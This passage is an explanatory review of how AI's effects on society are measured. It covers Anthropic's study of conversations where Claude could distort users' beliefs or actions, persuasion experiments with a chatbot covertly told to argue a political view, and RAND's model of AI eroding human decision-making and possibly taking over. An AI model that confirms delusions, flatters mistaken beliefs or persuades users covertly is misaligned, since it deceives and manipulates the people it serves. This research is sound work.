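They measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next. For example, someone who sends a message that Claude wrote may sincerely mean all of it.

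Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as coding help. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest for each kind of distortion. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, endorsing a questionable belief as moderate and confirming a delusion as severe.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
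| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

*Approximate share of conversations at each level, from Anthropic's summary of the study.*

When the researchers compared Opus with human raters, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the humans', but that is a loose standard for such rare events. If Opus wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe reality distortion in the table. In the other direction, the first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe.

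Some transcripts contained signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. Signs of reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of action distortion in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. It also rose within high-risk topics such as relationships, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. The sharp rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the increase continued for months after.

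A change in who gives ratings, and why, could produce the same trend. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 400 are complaints about basic mistakes and 30 (3%) are potentially disempowering. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the potentially disempowering share rises to 4.3% (30 of 700). A year of data is also too little to show how much the rate normally fluctuates.

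Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. They gave one less often than to others when there were signs that their value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. This is partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret as one of those signs. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false.

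The study cannot show whether anyone's judgement changed for long, because the researchers did not follow people from one conversation to the next. It also excludes people who never use Claude, including the ex-partner who receives the message. It has no counterfactual, so it cannot rule out that a sympathetic friend would have endorsed the same suspicions. Anthropic supplied the data, its models rated the conversations, and two of the four researchers worked there. The researchers published their instructions to the models, so other companies could repeat the analysis, but outsiders cannot check the ratings against the private conversations.

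### What users say about their own dependence

In the Elon University survey of May 2026, 39% of 1,163 chatbot users said they were growing overly dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Rainie and Anderson also report that 51% felt they were being lazy or taking shortcuts at least some of the time, and that 22% had felt manipulated. These answers are good evidence that many users are uneasy. But more users said AI had improved their critical thinking than said it had worsened it, and nobody can tell who is right without an earlier test of their critical thinking.

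To report a change in their own ability, people have to remember how well they used to think and guess how well they would think now without AI. What they have heard about AI may also influence their answers.

People are also poor judges of how their own beliefs have changed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports persuasion experiments in which participants' sense that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Someone who had come to believe several falsehoods could therefore sincerely tell a pollster that AI had made them better informed.

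### How long a change of opinion lasts

Researchers can measure a change in belief by asking for the same opinion before and after a conversation and comparing the change with that in a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in the United Kingdom to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. The participants then had a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

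The researchers followed up with the participants five to ten months later, and 2,782 rated their opinions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. A single conversation can therefore still have a small effect months later, but most of the effect disappears.

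*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use than a quarter of an hour with a chatbot that is trying to change the user's mind. The researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

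Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with an uncertainty interval that just touched zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the payment, these effects would have changed the vote by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the reason was that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But even among people whom the hidden persuasion reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

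### From one conversation to a whole population

A simple calculation shows what one has to assume to turn an experimental result into a national one. Suppose that a share r of the population has a persuasive conversation each month, and that each conversation moves opinion by d points at first. A share p of the conversations push in one direction and the rest push equally hard in the other. If a fraction k of any shift survives from one month to the next, the average shift in the population eventually settles at

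S = r·d·(2p − 1) / (1 − k)

Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 12.9 points, which is used here for d. If the effect faded at a constant rate to 1.9 points over ten months, k would be 0.826. If 1% of people have such a conversation each month and all the conversations push in the same direction, S is 0.01 × 12.9 / 0.174, or 0.74 points. If 60% of the conversations push one way and 40% the other, S is 0.15 points.

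Each part of the formula could be wrong:

- **Reach:** nobody knows r. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and most of those were probably not attempts to persuade.
- **Repetition:** the formula assumes that a tenth conversation works as well as the first. If everyone had one every month, it would predict a shift of 74 points on a 100-point scale, which is absurd. In the field experiment, the people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift more.
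- **Decay:** the effect may fade quickly at first and then hardly at all. If 1.9 points remained permanently after the first month, the population's shift would reach about 1.2 points after five years and keep growing. Two measurements cannot distinguish this from steady fading.
- **Opposing influences:** rival campaigns may respond with chatbots of their own, and people also discuss politics with one another, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

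In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect kept fading at that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, yet Hackenburg and colleagues still found about a seventh of their effect at that point. Together, these results suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then slowly, although the topics differed and the margins of error were wide.

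The main field experiment's result depends on fewer of these assumptions because it already reflects how rarely the subject comes up. If 65% of adults used a chatbot with such hidden instructions and nobody else was affected, a one-point change among users would be a 0.65-point change in the whole population. That could decide a close election, but it would be undetectable in a poll series that drifts by two points for other reasons.

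Both experiments also leave out the influence of ordinary chatbots, which may be the most important, because they compare a chatbot told to persuade with one that was not. If ordinary chatbots already nudge everyone's opinions in some direction, the control group in the field experiment was nudged too, and that effect cancels out of the comparison.

### RAND's model of who decides

Institutions can change even if nobody's opinions do, because AI may take over some of the deciding. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make this change measurable using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the group's choice by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. The model tracks how decisive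 coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and how many of their members are human.

On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. If AI systems replace two of the people, only one of those coalitions is entirely human, but its three members can still outvote the AI systems. If AI replaces a third person, no all-human coalition remains, and the three AI systems can decide every vote by themselves. The third replacement therefore matters far more than the first, although each changes only one seat.

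Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose influence. People may drop out of decisions, AI systems may gain votes, or AI may control the agenda by choosing which options people see. For example, if a program cuts 200 job applicants to five and a human panel picks one, the panel still has every vote but can choose only from the program's shortlist. The main result of Moon and Boudreaux's model is that this loss of influence has a formal end point, at which a single minimal coalition decides every question.

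A human dictator would also satisfy the definition, so that end point does not by itself require AI. The definition also does not make it permanent. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) gives three reasons why people might not recover control: the AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly. These empirical assumptions are plausible but untested. The model also treats AI systems as group members with their own preferences, and it needs a clear account of who can settle a decision. A board's voting rules provide that account, but it is missing in a ministry where officials defer to a trusted adviser.

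### Courts and scientific conferences

Courts offer some of the best institutional data because they record every case. In American federal courts, the share of non-prisoner civil cases in which someone represented themselves stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that it had reached 16.8% by fiscal year 2025. That is 4.7 percentage points above the top of the earlier range, which was only 2.6 points wide, so this is a much clearer detection than any change in opinion described above.

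Zhang and colleagues, who work for an AI company, also have some evidence about the cause. In 89 court districts, they compared these cases with petitions from prisoners, who presumably have less access to chatbots. Self-representation rose by 6.6 points more in the non-prisoner cases, or 5.7 after they adjusted for an earlier trend. The increase was especially large in several kinds of case that require a lot of drafting, as one would expect if AI were helping people write their own complaints.

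The text of the complaints is a second clue. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found signs of AI writing in 13.9% of complaints that did not use a standard form in civil rights and other statutory cases, after subtracting the false-positive rate from before generative AI. If the same share applied to all self-represented plaintiffs, AI-drafted complaints would make up about 2.4 points of the 5.6-point rise in self-representation that Cohen-Sasson found. AI's real contribution could be larger, because this estimate can miss people who edited the text or used AI only for advice, or smaller, because some people who used AI would have gone to court anyway.

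This is a change in who brings cases, and it may be welcome for people who cannot afford a lawyer. A separate question is whether AI changes how judges decide. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in how to use it, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. Districts with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved 6.3% more cases. Appeals fell slightly, and the researchers found little change in religious or gender bias in the language of judgments. But appeals are only a rough guide to whether decisions were right, and unbiased language does not guarantee an unbiased outcome. The trial included about half of the country's trial judges, and the researchers note that the effect of a single reform is usually too diffuse to detect in court statistics.

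The evidence on judges in the United States comes from a survey of 500 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, 1.8% (about two judges) used AI to "make decisions" and 4.5% (about five) used it to "inform decisions". A judge who reads an AI summary of the case law might not count that as informing a decision, although it is close to what RAND means by agenda control.

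Scientific conferences provide more direct evidence about decisions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an analysis by Russo Latona and colleagues of ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, where at least 15.8% of reviews appeared to involve AI. Papers that received such a review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers that did not. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. The researchers had to infer which reviews involved AI, so some other difference between reviewers could explain the gap. The conference's overall acceptance rate might not reveal the effect, because if organisers have room for a fixed number of papers, accepting more from one group means rejecting more from another.

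Two years later, the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that surveyed authors and committee members preferred these reviews to human ones for technical accuracy. But because every paper received an AI review, the organisers had no comparison group that year for measuring how the reviews affected acceptance.

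## Plans for measuring AI's effects continuously

Anyone who wants to follow AI's effects over several years has to plan early, because it is best to collect a baseline and set aside a comparison group before a technology arrives. A few organisations have begun or proposed regular measurements. Most of these record either how much people use AI or what has happened to them, so the link between the two still has to be worked out.

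### Trackers and indices

California's AI-Unemployment Tracker is the most developed of these projects. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts unemployment insurance claims by how exposed the claimant's last occupation is to AI. Claimants choose that occupation from a list, and the researchers measure its exposure both by GPT-4's ratings of tasks and by Claude use. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8% in 2017–19, but the researchers found no statistically significant rise statewide. Claims from these occupations did rise among graduates and in the San Francisco Bay Area, where TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker, finds no statewide layoff surge* puts the increase at more than 50%. The researchers do not attribute these increases to AI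 alone, because technology companies were also cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic.

One test of whether the tracker could detect job losses from AI used six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs. Claims from these employers' staff were about 100 a week beforehand and jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially among people from highly exposed jobs. This shows that the tracker can detect a sudden event on a known date. It is weaker evidence that the tracker can detect slow change, and claims would have jumped just as much if the employers had been cutting costs and using AI as an excuse.

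Small changes can also be misread if they aren't adjusted for the time of year. In September 2026, the number of highly exposed claims, by the measure that uses Claude data, fell by 9.1%, but Hyman and colleagues reported a modest increase after seasonal adjustment.

The Claude data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, which is closer to a record of the forcing. But Anthropic decides what to publish, and Claude's users are disproportionately in technology jobs. If many lawyers switched to Claude from another chatbot, legal work would look more exposed even though lawyers were using AI no more than before.

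Two other projects try to cover society more broadly. *Tracking AI Influence* is an online dashboard for gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and social systems, along with related news. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much power different groups, such as AI companies and the public, have over one another. It defines the concepts and recommends that an expert panel choose the indicators through repeated rounds of anonymous feedback.

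An index of this kind depends heavily on its weights. Suppose it combines AI companies' control of computing power, which rises from 60 to 80, with their control of data, which falls from 60 to 40. With equal weights the index stays at 60, but if computing power counts for 70%, the index rises to 68. Publishing the components separately would let readers see both changes.

| Project | What it measures | How often | Who controls the data | Exposure or outcome |
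|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's tracker | Unemployment claims, by AI exposure of the last job | Monthly | The state, which shares tables with University of California researchers | Both, but exposure is an estimate for the occupation |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Tasks that people give to Claude | Periodic releases | Anthropic | Exposure |
| *Tracking AI Influence* | AI's influence on the economy, culture and society | No stated schedule | The website's operator | Mainly exposure |
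| AI Power Disparity Index | Power of different groups over one another | Not yet running | Not yet settled | Outcome |

### What adoption figures miss

A rise in AI use may mean that people are losing control of their work or that they have found a good tool. In an adoption figure, a programmer who has AI write all her code counts as one user, whether she is building things she could never have built alone or approving code she does not understand.

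One proposal is to combine adoption figures with interviews and field studies of how people in each occupation use AI. Suppose an insurer's staff use AI for 80% of claims, and observers find that they approve a quarter of its suggestions without reading the claim. AI in effect decides 20% of all claims. If use rises to 90% the next year but the share approved this way falls to a tenth, AI decides only 9%, so people have more control even though adoption has risen.

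Field studies are expensive, staff may read more carefully when someone is watching, and interviews share the weaknesses of other self-reports. Managers could also deliberately insert errors into the AI's suggestions and count how many of them staff catch. This would be more objective than an interview, but it would test only for the kinds of error managers had thought of.

### Could people take the decisions back?

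Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking who makes decisions as well as who uses AI. Each change may look harmless on its own, so organisations and governments would record over many years how many people belong to the groups that can settle a decision. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes areas such as critical infrastructure and the military.

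They also advise organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. Such a test can reveal problems that a test of individual skill would miss. Suppose an office had 20 people who cleared 500 claims a week, or 25 each, and now has 12 who clear 600 with AI. If it switches the AI off for a week and each person clears 25 claims, the office will clear only 300, half its current workload, even though nobody has lost any skill.

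### An illustrative design for one skill

This design is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A government plans to give an AI assistant to caseworkers in 60 benefit offices. The assistant reads each claim and suggests a decision. Researchers want to know whether caseworkers become worse at finding errors in claims without the assistant's help.

1. **Staggered introduction.** All 60 offices work without the assistant for the first year. A lottery then decides which 20 receive it at the start of the second year, which 20 a year later and which 20 a year after that.
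2. **Tests without AI.** Every quarter, each caseworker checks 20 claims that contain known errors. They also conduct a mock interview with a claimant, a skill the assistant does not affect.
3. **Logged exposure.** The software records how often each caseworker uses the assistant and whether they open the claim before accepting its suggestion.
4. **A published plan.** Before any office receives the assistant, the researchers publish the fingerprint they expect, the threshold for a warning and the calculations they will use.
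5. **Independent analysis.** A university team holds the data and can publish without permission from the government or the supplier.

If the assistant weakens the skill, error-finding scores should fall relative to the other offices after each group's starting date, while interview scores should stay level. The fall should be larger among caseworkers who often accept suggestions unread, but this part of the fingerprint is weaker evidence because careless caseworkers may choose to work that way. A staff shortage would probably lower both scores, and a recession should affect all three groups at about the same time.

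Suppose that an office's average score varies by 4 points from quarter to quarter for other reasons, and that these variations are independent. The researchers compare the first 20 offices with the last 20, using each office's change from its first-year average. The standard error of the gap in any one quarter is

√(4² + 4²/4) × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 1.4 points

The comparison can continue for eight quarters, until the last group receives the assistant. Averaging the final four reduces the standard error to 0.9.

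The published plan should also state which results would count against an effect of AI. If the average gap in those last four quarters were zero, the 95% interval would run from about −1.8 to 1.8 points, which would rule out a loss of two points or more. A gap that opened before the assistant arrived, an equal fall in interview scores, or no fall in the second group after its own start would also count against an effect. Failing to reach the warning threshold would not be enough, since the study might have been too small to detect an effect.

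One limit of the design is that the quarterly tests give caseworkers some practice, which might preserve the skill that the researchers expect to fade. Two years may also be too short to detect the loss, especially if most of it occurs among new recruits who have never worked without the assistant.

### Choosing a threshold

A low threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. In the table, a "real loss" means the gap grows by half a point every quarter. The researchers raise the alarm the first time the gap exceeds the threshold.

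| Threshold | False alarm within two years if there is no effect | Warning within one year of a real loss | Warning within two years of a real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 points | 48% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 3.3 points | 7% | 30% | 91% |
| 4.4 points | 1% | 8% | 63% |

*Approximate chances in the illustrative design.*

The lowest threshold has only a 10% chance of a false alarm in any one quarter, but the chance of at least one false alarm across eight tests is higher. The highest threshold almost never gives a false alarm, but it has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a real loss until the last offices have the assistant, when there is no comparison group left.

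How much to trust an alarm also depends on how common such losses are. If one assistant in five causes a loss like this, about a third of alarms will be real at the lowest threshold, about three-quarters at the middle one, and more than nine in ten at the highest.

### Acting early or waiting

Policymakers have to make the same trade-off with much less information. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) uses the same phrase and warns that the evidence may arrive too late. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the UN report's launch (UN News, 2026).

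The case for acting before an effect has been attributed to AI is strongest when the loss would be hard to reverse. If an office has already let its experienced staff go, proving that AI weakened their skills will not bring them back. Waiting can also leave researchers without a comparison group.

But acting on a mistaken diagnosis can also do harm. If higher interest rates reduced the hiring of young workers, restricting AI would not restore their jobs. In the benefit offices, withdrawing a useful assistant would make claimants wait longer. Repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one. Ben Hyman, who helped build California's tracker, describes its purpose fairly cautiously in Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026), saying it helps policymakers make informed decisions "as more evidence becomes available".

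Whether to respond depends on the cost of the response as well as the strength of the evidence. A response that costs C and would prevent a loss worth L is worthwhile if its probability of success exceeds C/L. Suppose the loss of skill would cost 10 units. A monthly practice session without AI costs 1 unit, so it is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%. Withdrawing the assistant costs 8 units, so the probability must be above 80%. If both responses would work, an alarm at the lowest threshold justifies the practice sessions but not the withdrawal. The government could also choose by lottery which offices start the sessions first, to find out whether they help.

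These costs are harder to estimate for a change in public opinion or in how courts work. Governments could still start with measures that are cheap and easy to undo, such as keeping some staff trained to work without AI, and demand better evidence of the cause before imposing a ban.

### Bodies that assess the evidence

Even good measurements need someone to compare them and judge how much they show. The IPCC does this for governments, in main reports that have appeared five to eight years apart.

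The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed and Stanford University accepted in 2014, has no mandate from governments. Every five years, a standing committee recruits a new panel to answer the same questions. The third report came out in November 2026 and compares its answers to 12 questions with those from 2021, according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026). Repeating the questions makes change easier to see, but five years is a long interval for AI. ChatGPT launched and gained hundreds of millions of users between the second and third reports. On uncertainty, *HAI Seminar* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes the evidence on AI's effects on work as "contested", which shows that experts disagree but not how likely each view is to be right.

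The International AI Safety Report is closer to the IPCC because governments asked for it at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers, but its writers, unlike the IPCC's, have full discretion over the text. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between, so it can follow AI much more closely than AI100. The second edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems, though it also covers jobs and human autonomy.

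The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* says its rules require it to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says its contributors continued to disagree on several major and minor questions. The 2026 edition added scenarios and forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. These are useful for planning, but they don't estimate the probability that AI has already caused an observed change.

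The United Nations panel has the most formal mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel must report every year without prescribing policy, and the United Nations does not review or approve its findings. Its task includes recording disagreement as well as consensus. The members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript, and expect to publish a full one in 2027.

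Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not made clear how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Members do have to disclose their interests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between bodies with separate leaders.

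Any of these bodies could combine AI100's fixed questions with the IPCC's stated probabilities. For example, it could ask every year whether AI has reduced the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs, and answer with a probability and a range for the size of the effect. If the wording stayed the same, unlike the IPCC's, readers could see whether the evidence was getting stronger.
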